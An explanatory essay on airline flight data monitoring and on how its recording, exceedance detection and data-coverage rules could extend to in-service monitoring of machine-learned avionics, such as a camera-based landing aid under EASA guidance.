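# Flight data monitoring programs as a precedent for in-service monitoring of machine learning in aircraft

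## What flight data monitoring is, and why learned avionics functions need something like it

Flight data monitoring (FDM) is the routine analysis of data recorded on ordinary flights. Airlines that practise it do so to improve safety, and they undertake not to use the results to punish their crews. In the United States it is called flight operational quality assurance (FOQA), and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets world standards for aviation, calls it flight data analysis. Nearly all monitored flights end uneventfully, but airlines still study them because an approach flown much too fast is a warning even if the aircraft stops safely on the runway.

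Manufacturers have begun to build avionics functions with machine learning, and regulators have to decide how to check that these functions still perform in daily service as they did in the tests for their approval. Airlines have used flight data monitoring to work on a similar question about crews and conventional aircraft for about sixty years.

### The four steps of a program

The *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025) from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides a flight data monitoring program into four steps. The airline records flight parameters continuously throughout each flight, routinely collects the recordings from its aircraft, uses software to extract deviations from operating procedures and abnormal values, and uses the results to identify hazards, assess risks and make sure that its remedies work. A parameter is a single quantity, such as airspeed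 or flap position, that the aircraft's systems sample at a fixed rate.

Flight data monitoring (FDM) software can check, for example, whether an aircraft flew too fast with its flaps extended. It compares the airspeed at every sample with the limit for the current flap setting and marks any stretch of flight above the limit as an exceedance, or FDM event. An analyst must then confirm that the aircraft really was too fast (event validation), because a faulty sensor can produce a false exceedance. A single exceedance may reflect only one crew's mistake. If thirty crews in a month exceed the limit at the same point of the same arrival, the arrival procedure is the more likely cause, and the airline handles the matter through its safety management system (SMS), its formal process for finding hazards, assessing risks and checking remedies. Recording, detecting and validating exceedances does not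 make an airline safer unless it also acts on them.

Accident investigators use similar data, from the crash-protected flight data recorder (FDR), to work out why a particular flight went wrong, whereas FDM analysts start with thousands of flights and do not know whether anything went wrong on any of them. The US General Accounting Office drew this contrast in a 1997 report to Congress, reprinted in Flight Safety Foundation's *Aviation Safety* (1998), explaining that routine analysis is meant to find and correct problems in normal operations before they contribute to an accident. An investigator can spend months on a single flight, but FDM analysts have to rely mostly on software to select the flights that a person should examine, and much of the difficulty of monitoring lies in that selection.

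### History

In 1958 the US Civil Aeronautics Administration mandated flight data recorders. The first ones recorded six parameters: time, airspeed, heading, altitude, vertical acceleration and the time of radio transmissions. Some airlines soon saw a use for such recordings beyond crash investigation. Flight Safety Foundation's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004) traces the world's flight data monitoring programs to work by British Airways' predecessor companies and TAP Air Portugal in the early 1960s.

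American airlines were late to adopt flight data monitoring. The Foundation, a non-profit body that promotes aviation safety, held workshops on the subject in 1989 and 1990 and completed a study for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, in 1993. That study coined the term FOQA, found about 25 airlines with such programs, and urged US airlines to adopt them. By the end of 1997, about 33 foreign airlines and four American ones (Alaska, Continental, United and US Airways) had programs, according to the General Accounting Office. The FAA's preliminary estimate was that a program of 50 aircraft would cost about $760,000 a year and save $1.65 million in fuel, engine maintenance and accidents, so cost does not explain the delay. The chief obstacle was the fear that the data would reach enforcement officers, newspapers or courts, and the 1993 study had warned the FAA to settle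 that issue before publishing any guidance. Congress passed a law protecting voluntarily submitted safety information in 1996, the related regulations began to take effect in 2001, and the FAA published its guidance, Advisory Circular 120-82, in April 2004.

In 2001, ICAO's council adopted an amendment that recommended FDM from January 2002 for aircraft above 20,000 kg and required it as a standard from 1 January 2005 for those above 27,000 kg. An ICAO official told Flight Safety Foundation that the amendment was partly a compromise to spare operators of smaller aircraft undue cost. By September 2002, about 70 airlines had fully working programs and another 50 were setting them up.

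### Who must have a program

The EU's air operations rules keep the 27,000 kg threshold, requiring airlines to run an FDM program for every aeroplane above that take-off mass that they use for commercial air transport. Commercial operators of offshore helicopters must also run one for helicopters that are required to carry an FDR. In the United States, FDM programs remain voluntary for airlines.

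The European rules required a program, but when EASA reviewed them it found no minimum performance objectives for recovering, processing or analysing the data, and no minimum list of risks that a program should cover. French investigators had already encountered the lack of such a list after a serious incident in 2017, when an Airbus A340 took off from El Dorado airport in Colombia. They recommended that European operators monitor take-off performance, or at least long take-offs. The 2025 decision supplies both the objectives and the list, and applies from 2027, two years after publication. Under one entry on the list, programs should watch for signs that the airworthiness of the aircraft itself may be affected. This extends FDM beyond the conduct of crews to the behaviour of aircraft systems, learned or not.

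### A learned landing aid

A hypothetical landing aid illustrates the problem with learned functions. A camera in the nose of an aircraft takes images during the approach, and a neural network uses each image to estimate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the runway centreline, how far above or below the proper descent path, and how far from the runway threshold. A display shows these estimates to the pilot, who flies the aircraft. According to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*, the Swiss company Daedalean studied a real counterpart, a visual landing guidance system, in its first joint project with EASA, which includes that system among the use cases in its concept paper on machine learning.

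The engineers trained the network on images for which they knew the aircraft's true position, tested it on other images, and froze it before approval. Because it doesn't learn in service, the same image always yields the same estimate. If the aid gets worse over the years, the cause is a change in the images the network receives.

With conventional avionics, the developer writes down what the software must do and traces the code back to those requirements. In a neural network that recognises runways, no line of code specifies what a runway looks like. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that the behaviour of a learned model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it. The argument for approval therefore depends heavily on a description of the conditions that the data must represent. This is the operational design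 domain (ODD), the declared range and distribution of operating conditions in which the function is meant to perform as approved. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) places the ODD at the centre of learning assurance, EASA's counterpart to the assurance process for traditional software. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) derives the ODD from a concept of operations, an account of the wider operational domain and a breakdown of the system's functions, and notes that EASA prescribes no tools or processes for this work.

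For the landing aid, the ODD might specify daylight, visibility of at least five kilometres, paved runways with standard markings, and descent angles between 2.5 and 3.5 degrees. It would also state how often each condition is expected to occur, for instance that one approach in twenty is to a wet runway.

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data on which the engineers trained and tested the model. Fresh snow covering the runway markings is an example, if no image in the data showed it. If the operational design domain (ODD) excludes snow, the pilot has an operating limit to follow and should not use the aid. The problem is harder when the ODD permits winter operations but nobody collected images of covered markings, because the approach is then legitimate even though the data included nothing like it. Combinations of conditions cause the same trouble. The data may include many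 images of wet runways and many of low sun, but hardly any of low sun glaring off a wet runway.

Distribution shift, or drift, is a change over time in the inputs a function receives in service, relative to those its designers assumed at approval. It can raise the error rate even when the model is unchanged and every image is of a familiar kind. Suppose the aid makes an unacceptably large error on 1% of images of wet runways and 0.1% of images of dry ones. If one approach in twenty is to a wet runway, as the ODD assumed, the overall rate is 0.145%. If an airline moves its aircraft to a rainy coast where two approaches in five are to wet runways, the rate rises to 0.46%, about three times as high. Changes to airports' runway lighting or a camera window that slowly clouds over could also shift the inputs.

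### What a clean test leaves open

Approval tests show how a system performs in the conditions they cover. Suppose the manufacturer tests the landing aid on 10,000 independent images and it makes no unacceptable errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of seeing no such errors would be (1 − p) to the power of 10,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.0003. The manufacturer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the aid makes an unacceptable error on no more than 0.03% of images *drawn from the same conditions as the test*.

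Now let 1% of the images in service come from conditions that the test did not include. The rate that matters to the airline is

failure rate in service = 0.99 × (rate in tested conditions) + 0.01 × (rate in untested conditions).

The test limits only the first rate, and the second could be anything from zero to one. If the aid failed on every image from the untested conditions, the rate in service would be about 1.03%, or 34 times the bound from the test. Ten million more images from the old conditions would barely lower this rate, because they would shrink only the first term. The assumption that the images are independent is also generous, because a camera taking ten frames a second gathers a thousand nearly identical images in under two minutes of a single approach.

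The manufacturer can photograph snow, which is worth doing but covers only the conditions somebody thought of. It can also fit a safeguard on board. EASA suggests monitoring the output of the learned part and switching to a traditional backup system when something is wrong. This protects the flight in progress. But if the aid drops out on a third of all approaches to one airport, each crew will see an isolated nuisance, and somebody will notice the pattern only by examining the records of many flights together.

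EASA's guidance is similar. Before approval, the applicant should set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking that the design assumptions hold. In service, the applicant should use operational data to detect problems and then resolve them, which the agency calls continuous safety assessment. This closely resembles FDM. The main difference at this level is that the guidance is meant for the company seeking approval, whereas in FDM the airline collects the recordings and acts on them.

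### Where EASA's rules stand

None of this is binding yet. Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people (Level 1, which includes the landing aid) or works with them as part of a team (Level 2). EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. EASA published the first formal proposal for rules, NPA 2025-07 (listed in *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*), on 10 November 2025. It presents the proposal as aviation's response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, and the terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the rulemaking on Issue 2. EASA (2026) released a Proposed Issue 3 in June, open for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, which is advanced automation in which the human may be absent.

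A second proposal is expected to incorporate the general framework into the rules for particular domains of aviation. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that it was due in 2026. It had not appeared by 10 September, when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described it as still to come and reported that the agency had yet to respond to comments on the first proposal.

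Product approvals have been slower than makers hoped. According to Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, Daedalean expected certification by early 2025 for a camera-based system that helps the single pilot of a small aircraft spot other traffic. There seems to be no public report that the system was certified. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* suggested that the first approvals might go to runway overrun alerting systems, which warn a crew that the runway may be too short for the landing in progress. EASA has since approved one for Embraer's E-Jet E2 family, but Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) describes algorithms that use speed, mass, flap setting, braking capacity and runway condition, and does not mention machine learning, so the system should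 not be counted as the first certified learned function. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025), which compares the American and European approaches, still identified both technical and procedural barriers to using machine learning in safety-critical aircraft systems.

Issue 2 restricts which learned functions could come first. Aviation engineers give each item of software or hardware an assurance level based on the harm an error in it could do, from level A (catastrophic) and level B (hazardous) down to E. Higher levels require more evidence from the developer. EASA "will initially accept" only applications whose learned parts contain no item at level A or B. It also rules out lowering the level of an item within the learned part, which designers can sometimes justify elsewhere by pointing to an independent backup. EASA cites limited experience and the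 lack, so far, of accepted ways to meet some of the harder objectives at the top levels. It did not mention relaxing the limit when it announced Proposed Issue 3, so Issue 2 remains the safer guide until a final text replaces it.

The limit probably excludes any version of the landing aid that a pilot would depend on in fog, where an unnoticed position error could destroy the aircraft. A version for clear daylight, when the pilot can see the runway, has a better chance. EASA says it will revisit the limit once it has experience with the techniques, and the first in-service experience will have to come from modest functions like the daylight version. Errors in these functions will seldom cause accidents that investigators would examine, so the evidence will have to come from ordinary flights.

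## Recording: from flight parameters to the inputs and outputs of a learned function

Crews rarely report on uneventful flights, so what an airline can learn from them depends on what the aircraft recorded. Engineers designed today's recording systems for quantities such as airspeed and flap position, which need only a few bits each. The hypothetical landing aid reduces a camera image of millions of numbers to three position estimates. Existing recordings could easily hold the estimates but not the images. From the estimates alone, an analyst can often tell that the aid was wrong but seldom why.

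### From the sensor to the airline's server

A computer calculates airspeed from the air pressure in a probe on the outside of the aircraft. It sends the value along a digital line, or data bus, to the cockpit displays, the autopilot and other equipment, including the flight data acquisition unit. At fixed moments, this unit takes the latest value of every parameter on its list and packs the values, in a fixed order, into a single stream of bits. In a common arrangement, the unit feeds this stream to both the flight data recorder (FDR) and the quick access recorder (QAR).

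The FDR typically holds the last 25 hours of flight and writes over anything older. Its armoured casing makes it awkward to use for daily work. The QAR is unarmoured, but the airline can easily retrieve its data. On some aircraft a mechanic removes a memory card and somebody uploads its contents, while on others the recorder sends its files over a wireless link after the flight. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Part-SPA* (2025), which covers offshore helicopters, describes both arrangements and a third, in which onboard equipment processes the data during the flight. Even then, the agency wants the operator to recover the complete raw data afterwards for in-depth analysis.

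On the ground, the airline's flight data monitoring (FDM) software converts the recorded bits back into speeds, angles and altitudes and runs its checks on them. These data can differ from what the pilots saw, because aircraft do not record everything shown on the displays, and EASA warns that a recorded value may come from a different source than the instrument's. If, for example, the acquisition unit takes the landing aid's estimates directly from the computer that runs the network, and the cockpit display freezes, the recording will contain good estimates throughout even though the pilot was following an old one. An analyst could detect this discrepancy only if the aircraft also recorded the state of the display.

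### Frames, sampling rates and the decoding map

On many airliners the data stream follows the ARINC 717 industry standard, which divides time into four-second frames, each made of four one-second subframes. A subframe contains a fixed number of 12-bit words, for instance 1,024. The first is a synchronisation word, a fixed pattern that lets software find the start of the subframe, and each remaining position belongs to a particular parameter. Vertical acceleration changes quickly, so it may have eight positions in each subframe, while fuel quantity may have one in each frame.

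At 1,024 words a second, the aircraft records 12,288 bits, or 1,536 bytes. A two-hour flight therefore produces about 11 MB, no more than a few phone photos.

Such a compact recording can miss brief faults. The landing aid makes ten estimates a second. Suppose the frame has room for only one of them, and a fault makes the sideways estimate jump by 15 metres for three images in a row. The recorded estimate has a three in ten chance of being one of the three faulty ones. Even then, the analyst sees only a single odd value that looks much like a recording error.

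Timing mismatches in a recording can create apparent errors. An aircraft on approach covers about 70 metres a second. If the recording pairs the aid's estimate of the distance to the threshold with a satellite position half a second older, the aid will appear to be wrong by 35 metres even when its estimate is exact. The same false error will recur on every approach, so analysing more flights will only make it look better established.

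The size of the smallest recordable step also matters. A 12-bit word can take 4,096 values, which is plenty for flap position but too few for latitude. Avionics commonly encode latitude in steps of 180 degrees divided by 2 to the power of 20, or about 19 metres on the ground. Steps of that size can show which airport an aircraft landed at, but they are too coarse for checking a camera that should be accurate to within five metres.

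The stream contains no labels, so the software needs a decoding map to identify word 217, say, as airspeed. For each parameter, the map gives the positions in the frame, the bits to read, the scale, the sign convention and the unit. Two aircraft of the same type may need different maps if the manufacturer delivered them years apart or the airline modified one.

Some decoding errors are obvious. If the landing aid's sideways estimate has a step of 0.1 metres and the map wrongly treats it as a number without a sign, an aircraft 5 metres left of the centreline will appear to be more than 400 metres to the right. A wrong scale is harder to notice. If a software update changes the step from 0.1 to 0.125 metres and nobody updates the map, a true deviation of 20 metres decodes as 16, and a check with a threshold of 18 metres misses it. Every deviation shrinks by a fifth but remains plausible, so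 the airline might conclude that the update had improved the aid.

EASA recommends FDM software that can export the decoding information in a standard format, such as ARINC 647A, and keep a history of changes to that information. An airline that changes its FDM software or service should also keep the old one running for several months to check the new one's results. For a learned function, the history of changes needs to include the model version too, since a new model may output the same quantities on a different scale.

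EASA originally proposed requiring airlines to document how well each parameter must perform for their algorithms to give accurate results. It dropped the requirement after the public consultation, during which the requirement came to be seen as too demanding. Airlines are therefore largely left to handle the sampling problem themselves. For a learned function, the design approval holder is better placed to specify the sampling rates and step sizes, because its engineers know how fast the outputs can change and how large an error matters.

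Checks will be more systematic for helicopters that receive their first individual certificate of airworthiness on or after 1 January 2029. The operator has 90 days from starting to fly such a helicopter to make sure that the FDM data include every parameter the rules require of the FDR. In that time it should also verify that these parameters meet the industry standard for range, sampling interval, accuracy and resolution. It may rely on the manufacturer's or installer's documents, so the check can pass even if the aircraft transmits something different from what they describe. The required parameters are mostly conventional ones such as speed and attitude, so a manufacturer would probably have to add the landing aid's outputs to the recording on its own initiative.

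### How many flights, and how soon

The date for new aircraft is one of the minimum standards that EASA adopted with *Executive Director Decision 2025/020/R* (2025). An operator with 20 or more aircraft under the FDM requirement should have valid data from at least 80% of the flights those aircraft made in the past 12 months. For smaller fleets the figure is 60%. Aircraft that made fewer than 50 flights in that period do not count. These figures come from the helicopter text, but EASA copied its aeroplane conditions into that text wherever they did not depend on the type of aircraft, so airlines should expect the same figures.

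The other targets are time limits. The operator should be able to notice within 22 days, or before the aircraft makes 10 more flights, that data have stopped arriving from it, and may choose which of the two limits to use. It should repair the fault within 120 days of learning of it. It should process at least 80% of collected flights within 22 days, or before the same aircraft makes 10 more flights. Two years from the decision's publication is 5 December 2027, though EASA's consolidated rules give 1 January 2028 as the starting date for one of the provisions the decision amended.

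A large airline that just meets both 80% targets has on-time results for 64% of its flights. A small operator that recovers 60% has them for 48%. If an anomaly occurs on a single flight, the large airline has a one-in-five chance of having no data on it. If it occurs on three flights and the gaps fall at random, the chance of missing all three is 0.8%.

Gaps in the data may well not be random. Cards come back late from outstations with few staff, and wireless transfers fail where coverage is poor. If the rainy coastal base in the earlier example of distribution shift is also slow to return its cards, the data that arrive will be mostly from dry runways, and the airline will see no sign of a problem.

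An airline can also meet a fleet-wide target while one aircraft provides no FDM data for months. Suppose a camera window slowly clouds over on an aircraft whose QAR has failed, and the airline takes 22 days to notice the failed QAR and another 120 to repair it. At five flights a day, the aircraft makes 710 flights without providing FDM data, but in a fleet of 100 this is only 1% of flights, so the airline still meets its target. EASA first proposed an 80% target for each aeroplane. Commenters objected that spare parts can take a long time to arrive and that an airline might move recorders between aircraft just to meet the target. EASA accepted the fleet-wide version, so only the limits for noticing and repairing a failed feed now restrict how long one aircraft can go unmonitored.

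A three-week delay in processing data matters little for a fault that develops over months, but it matters more for a bad software release. Suppose an airline installs a new version of the landing aid on 100 aircraft at once, and the version makes a serious error on one approach in a thousand. At five flights a day per aircraft, the fleet makes 11,000 approaches in 22 days, so about 11 serious errors are expected before the first day's data are overdue for processing. If the airline starts with five aircraft and waits for their data, they make only 550 approaches in the same period, and the expected number of errors falls to about one in every two trials. This limits the harm, but the trial may well end without revealing the fault.

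The 22-day limit reflects the time needed to handle memory cards more than any estimate of how long a hazard may safely last. EASA originally proposed 15 days, but operators replied that this was too short for aircraft whose recorders need a manual download and for business jets that fly rarely and to scattered destinations. EASA encourages operators to do better than the minimum requirement, and an airline with wireless recorders can have its data within hours. Many aircraft can also send short text reports by radio or satellite during flight, which airlines have long used to monitor engines. A landing aid could send a few dozen bytes whenever one of its monitors trips, well before the full recording reaches the server, but errors that no monitor detects could be found only after the full recording arrives.

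### What EASA wants recorded from a learned function

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning gives three purposes for recording data from an AI-based system. Operators use the data to monitor the safety of their operations, and EASA cites FDM as an example. The applicant, normally the company that designed the function, uses it for continuous safety assessment. Investigators use it after an accident or incident.

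These users need different recordings. An airline needs a small record of every flight soon after it ends. The designer needs records from all the airlines that use its function, with enough of the inputs to run the model again. Investigators need everything from the last minutes of one flight, on a recorder that survives impact and fire. A QAR may burn with the aircraft, so a manufacturer that relies on it for all three purposes may have no recording to give investigators.

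The concept paper turns the purposes into objectives for the applicant. Under SA-02, the applicant should identify which data to record for the continuous safety assessment. Under EXP-08, the recording should include the results of the function's on-board monitors, such as a flag that an image lies outside the operational design domain (ODD). Under EXP-09, the applicant should provide the means to record and retrieve the operational data needed after the flight to explain the function's behaviour. For safety monitoring, the data should let an analyst determine when each deviation happened and how large it was, reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, and follow longer-term trends.

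An analyst can date and measure a deviation from numbers alone if the aircraft also records its true position. Rebuilding the sequence of inputs is much more demanding because the landing aid's inputs are images. To follow a trend, the airline also needs records of uneventful approaches. Thirty bad estimates in a month are a 10% rate if the airline flew 300 approaches and a 1% rate if it flew 3,000. Airlines already keep such records for conventional data, and EASA's guidance describes keeping a selection of parameters from every flight, including flights on which the software found nothing.

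The numbering and wording of the objectives come from Issue 2. EASA's first formal rule proposal and Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper may change them before anything becomes binding, so a manufacturer should check its recording plan against the final text.

Under the concept paper, the applicant should make recording possible, whereas under the FDM conditions, the airline should collect and process what its aircraft record. The FDM conditions also say that the operator of an offshore helicopter should monitor any caution or warning to the crew that suggests an airworthiness problem, but only if the airborne system collects the necessary parameters. An airline could therefore comply fully with the FDM conditions even if its QAR received nothing from the landing aid. Somebody has to connect the aid to the acquisition unit, find room in the frame and update the decoding map, and this is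 cheapest while the manufacturer is designing the installation.

### A record for the landing aid

The table below sketches what such an aid might contribute to the normal data stream during an approach. The rates are illustrative.

| What the aircraft records | Times a second | 12-bit words a second | What an analyst can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways, vertical and distance estimates | 10 | 30 | Date and measure each error |
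| Confidence in each estimate | 10 | 30 | Find errors made with high confidence |
| Flags from the on-board monitors | 10 | 10 | Check whether a monitor tripped |
| Model and software version | 1 | 2 | Separate results before and after an update |
| Independent position, with its own error estimate | 4 | 40 | Calculate the aid's error |
| Whether the aid was on, and what the display showed | 1 | 1 | Relate the aid's output to the crew's response |

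The total is 113 words a second, which is about 11% of a 1,024-word frame, or roughly 10 kB for a minute of approach. If the aircraft's frame has enough spare room, the numerical part of the record takes almost no storage or bandwidth.

Without the independent position, an analyst can see that the aid's estimate jumped but cannot recognise an estimate that was steadily wrong by ten metres. This position could come from satellite navigation, supported by the radio altimeter and, where the airport has one, the instrument landing system. It must not come from a source that the aid uses, because both could then be wrong in the same way. It also has to be much more accurate than the aid, and the analyst needs the surveyed position of each runway to compare the two. A mistake in the survey data for one runway would make the aid look faulty only at that runway.

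The flight data already include part of the crew's response. If the pilot abandons the approach or turns sharply back towards the centreline, the control movements and engine power will show it. A record of whether the pilot switched the aid off would be new, and it would be useful because a pilot who can see the runway is a good judge of whether the aid is wrong. It would also describe a named person's conduct, so the airline would have to protect it like other FDM data.

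Some of the context can come from outside the aircraft. EASA lists linking flight data with weather data and occurrence reports among the useful features of FDM software. An analyst could use airport weather reports to separate approaches to wet runways from approaches to dry ones without examining any images. Those reports will not show low sun glaring off the wet surface or tyre rubber covering the markings, so someone has to look at the camera images to find such causes.

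Images are far larger than the other data in the record. An uncompressed colour image of 1920 × 1080 pixels, at three bytes per pixel, takes up 6.2 MB. Recording ten images a second for one minute produces 3.7 GB, more than 300 times the flight data from a two-hour flight. If each aircraft in a fleet of 100 made five approaches a day and recorded one minute of each, the fleet would produce nearly 1.9 TB a day. Over a mobile link of 20 megabits a second, the two hours of flight data would take about four seconds to send and the minute of video about 25 minutes. Many short-haul aircraft spend not much longer than that at the gate.

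Compression reduces the storage that images need, but the usual methods achieve large savings by discarding detail. Although the lost detail rarely matters to a person looking at the image, a neural network may give a different estimate for the compressed image than for the original, and then the designer cannot reproduce the fault. To rerun the model exactly, the designer needs the numbers that entered the network, after any cropping or brightness correction. If the fault lies in the correction itself, the designer also needs the original camera image.

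A workable compromise is to keep full images only from selected moments. The aircraft could save 20 images, two seconds' worth, whenever a monitor trips. If that happens on 1% of approaches, a fleet of 100 aircraft saves about 100 images a day. But an airline that saved only these would learn nothing about the errors its monitors fail to detect, so the aircraft should also save one image from a random moment in every approach, which adds 500 a day. The 600 images take up 3.7 GB, as much as one minute of continuous video from a single aircraft.

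The random images are a representative sample of conditions in service, such as how many approaches are to wet runways, but they rarely capture brief faults. The random image from a one-minute approach has a one-in-thirty chance of capturing a fault that lasts two seconds. If such a fault occurs on 1% of the fleet's approaches, or five a day, the airline will collect one image of it about every six days, and someone must still recognise the fault in the image.

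The aircraft could instead keep all the video on board for a while and send only the numerical record. The airline's software would compare the aid's estimates with the independent position and request images from the approaches on which they disagree. At five approaches a day, 22 days of uncompressed video takes about 410 GB. EASA also wants operators to validate at least 80% of significant events within 15 days of detecting them, and keeping the video for those 15 extra days raises the total to about 690 GB. An ordinary solid-state drive holds that much, although a unit for aircraft must withstand heat and vibration and needs approval as part of the installation. The aircraft should keep the video for longer than the airline actually takes to process the data, or it will overwrite the images before anyone requests them.

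EASA expects airlines to keep all flight data at least until they have analysed the valid significant events. This minimum may be too short for a learned function. If one airline discovers a fault in March, the function's designer will want to search other airlines' data from January and February for it, including data from flights on which nobody noticed anything.

### Keeping features instead of images

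In a network like the one in the landing aid, early layers respond to edges and textures, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. The last layer calculates the position estimates from a few hundred numbers, called features, that summarise the image. A designer short of storage might keep the features and discard the image.

Storing 512 features of 16 bits each takes 1,024 bytes per image, compared with 6.2 million for the image itself. At ten images a second, a minute of recording takes 0.6 MB instead of 3.7 GB. The features would still not fit into the normal data stream, because they amount to 81,920 bits a second, nearly seven times the capacity of the whole 1,024-word frame. The aid would have to write them to a separate file, which needs the same clock as the flight data to avoid the half-second error described earlier.

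Features are good for statistics because an airline can store them for every approach. The designer can compare this month's features with those of the training images to see whether the inputs have shifted. The designer can also rerun the last step of the function on the recorded features and check that it produces the recorded estimates.

The designer cannot recover information that the network discarded while computing the features. Training teaches a network to keep what helped with the training images and ignore the rest. Suppose a plough leaves a straight bank of snow ten metres inside the edge of the runway, and the network mistakes it for the edge. The features may then be almost the same as for a clear runway seen from ten metres to one side. If two images produce identical features, everything that software calculates from those features will also be identical, including the position,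 the confidence and any score for how unusual the input is. The aid would give a wrong position with high confidence, and a search for unusual features would find nothing, although anyone looking at the image would see the snow.

Features also lose much of their value when the designer replaces the model. The 40th feature of a retrained network may respond to something quite different from the 40th feature of the old one, so the designer cannot use features alone to continue a trend across the update. The designer needs the original images to do that, to test whether the new network would have worked in the snow, or to train a later version.

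Small images would add little data. A colour image reduced to 240 × 135 pixels takes up about 97 kB uncompressed, so one a second for a minute comes to less than 6 MB, roughly half the flight data from a two-hour flight. At that size a person can still recognise snow, fog or low sun, though not a faded marking. In the snow bank case, with the independent position also recorded, an analyst could find the ten-metre error in the numerical record and a possible cause in the small images. The airline could then request the full video from the aircraft while it was still stored on board.

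## Exceedance detection in airline practice

A fleet of 20 aircraft, each flying five times a day, makes 3,000 flights a month. Small monitoring teams typically have one or two members, according to EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2024-02* (2024), so they depend on software to pick out the flights worth examining. EOFDM's *Flight Data Monitoring Analysis Techniques and Principles* (2021), a guide by a voluntary forum of European operators, uses the term "event algorithm" for a search for exceedances and "trigger logic" for the conditions that the search checks.

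### The basic algorithm

An event algorithm for one parameter needs a search window, a threshold and a minimum duration. The window matters because 200 knots is normal early in the descent but alarming at 300 feet. The minimum duration keeps the software from reacting to a brief gust or a single bad sample.

Let x(t) be the value of the parameter at time t, W the window, T the threshold and d the minimum duration. The software declares an event if it finds a stretch of time from a to b, inside W, such that

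x(t) > T for all t from a to b, and b − a ≥ d.

For a quantity that can be too low, the first inequality points the other way. The event's duration is b − a, and its peak is the highest value of x(t) in that stretch. An airline could grade severity by the peak alone, but then a one-second spike would rank as high as a long exceedance. Pairing each threshold with its own minimum duration avoids this. With thresholds T₁ < T₂ < T₃ and durations d₁, d₂ and d₃,

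severity = the largest k for which x(t) stays above Tₖ for at least dₖ.

Most events combine several conditions. In an example from Airbus' *Flight Data Analysis (FDA), a Predictive Tool for Safety Management System (SMS)*, the software finds an aircraft above the proper descent path at 1,200, 800 and 400 feet and combines the three findings into one event, a continuously high approach.

### An unstable approach

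Pilots call an approach unstable when the aircraft nears the runway too high, too fast, out of line or without its flaps and landing gear set for landing. *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022) gives a complete algorithm for finding such approaches. It comes from Data4Safety, a European data-sharing program that EASA coordinates, but it isn't official EASA guidance. The program's experts tested 12 criteria on about 1.4 million flights by eight aircraft models, all jets above 27,000 kg.

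The software applies the criteria below 1,000 feet. Most criteria have a lower and an upper threshold, and the severity level depends on the height as well:

| Height | Beyond the lower threshold | Beyond the upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 500 ft | Level 1 | Level 2A |
| Below 500 ft | Level 2B | Level 3 |

An approach counts as unstable if three different criteria trigger above 500 feet or if one triggers below 500 feet. It receives the highest level that any of its criteria reached.

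A hypothetical 65-tonne airliner landing with its flaps at 40 degrees has a reference landing speed (Vref) of 141 knots in Data4Safety's sample table. The lower threshold for high airspeed is Vref plus 20 knots, or 161 knots, and the upper threshold is Vref plus 35 knots, or 176 knots. In this example, the aircraft arrives above the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the descent path, and the crew descends steeply to regain it. Pilots measure deviation from the glideslope in dots on an instrument scale.

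| Height | What the aircraft did | Lower and upper thresholds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 910 ft | More than 1 dot high for 4 s | 1 dot for 5 s; 2 dots for 5 s | No trigger |
| 1,000 to 850 ft | Descended faster than 1,200 ft/min for 7 s, peak 1,380 | 1,200 for 5 s; 1,500 for 3 s | Level 1 |
| 1,000 to 790 ft | Flew faster than 161 kt for 11 s, peak 169 | 161 for 3 s; 176 for 3 s | Level 1 |
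| About 400 ft | Flew faster than 161 kt for 4 s, peak 165 | 161 for 3 s; 176 for 3 s | Level 2B |

Above 500 feet, the approach does not count as unstable because it meets only two of the three criteria needed, descent rate and airspeed. The aircraft may have been too high for half a minute before it reached 1,000 feet, but if the software counts only the time inside the window, it records four seconds, one second too few to meet the third criterion. The second period of excess speed, at 400 feet, is then enough by itself to make the approach unstable at level 2B.

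### Where the thresholds come from

Some thresholds are aircraft limits, such as the maximum speed for each flap position. Others come from the airline's standard operating procedures, which might require crews to abandon an approach that is too fast at a given height. CASA's *Flight Data Analysis Programmes (FDAP) for air transport operations* (2025), guidance from the Australian regulator, also mentions engine makers' performance data and airfield layout.

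When neither a limit nor a procedure provides a threshold, analysts can derive one from past flights. Low thrust on approach is a hazard because an engine near idle needs several seconds to deliver full power if the crew has to climb away. Data4Safety's experts measured thrust by N1, the speed of the engine's low-pressure shaft as a percentage. They found that fitting a threshold to each combination of aircraft and engine was more accurate than using a single one, such as 30% or 35%, for all aircraft types. They therefore set the threshold at the first percentile, the value that 1% of N1 readings on approach fall below, and required N1 to stay below it for 10 seconds.

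A percentile describes what crews usually do, which may differ from what is safe. If crews across the fleet gradually adopt lower thrust and the airline recalculates the percentile every year, the threshold falls too. One reading in a hundred will still lie below it, so the number of events may hardly change. To detect the drift, the airline has to keep the old threshold and count events against it.

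A threshold that suits one airport can also be wrong for another. On a standard 3-degree path at a ground speed of 125 knots, an aircraft descends at about 660 feet a minute. Some city airports have a 5.5-degree path, which requires about 1,220 feet a minute at the same speed. With Data4Safety's lower threshold of 1,200 feet a minute, every well-flown approach there could produce an event. Airports in noise-sensitive areas may also use steeper paths. CASA notes that the software can apply different rules to different airports.

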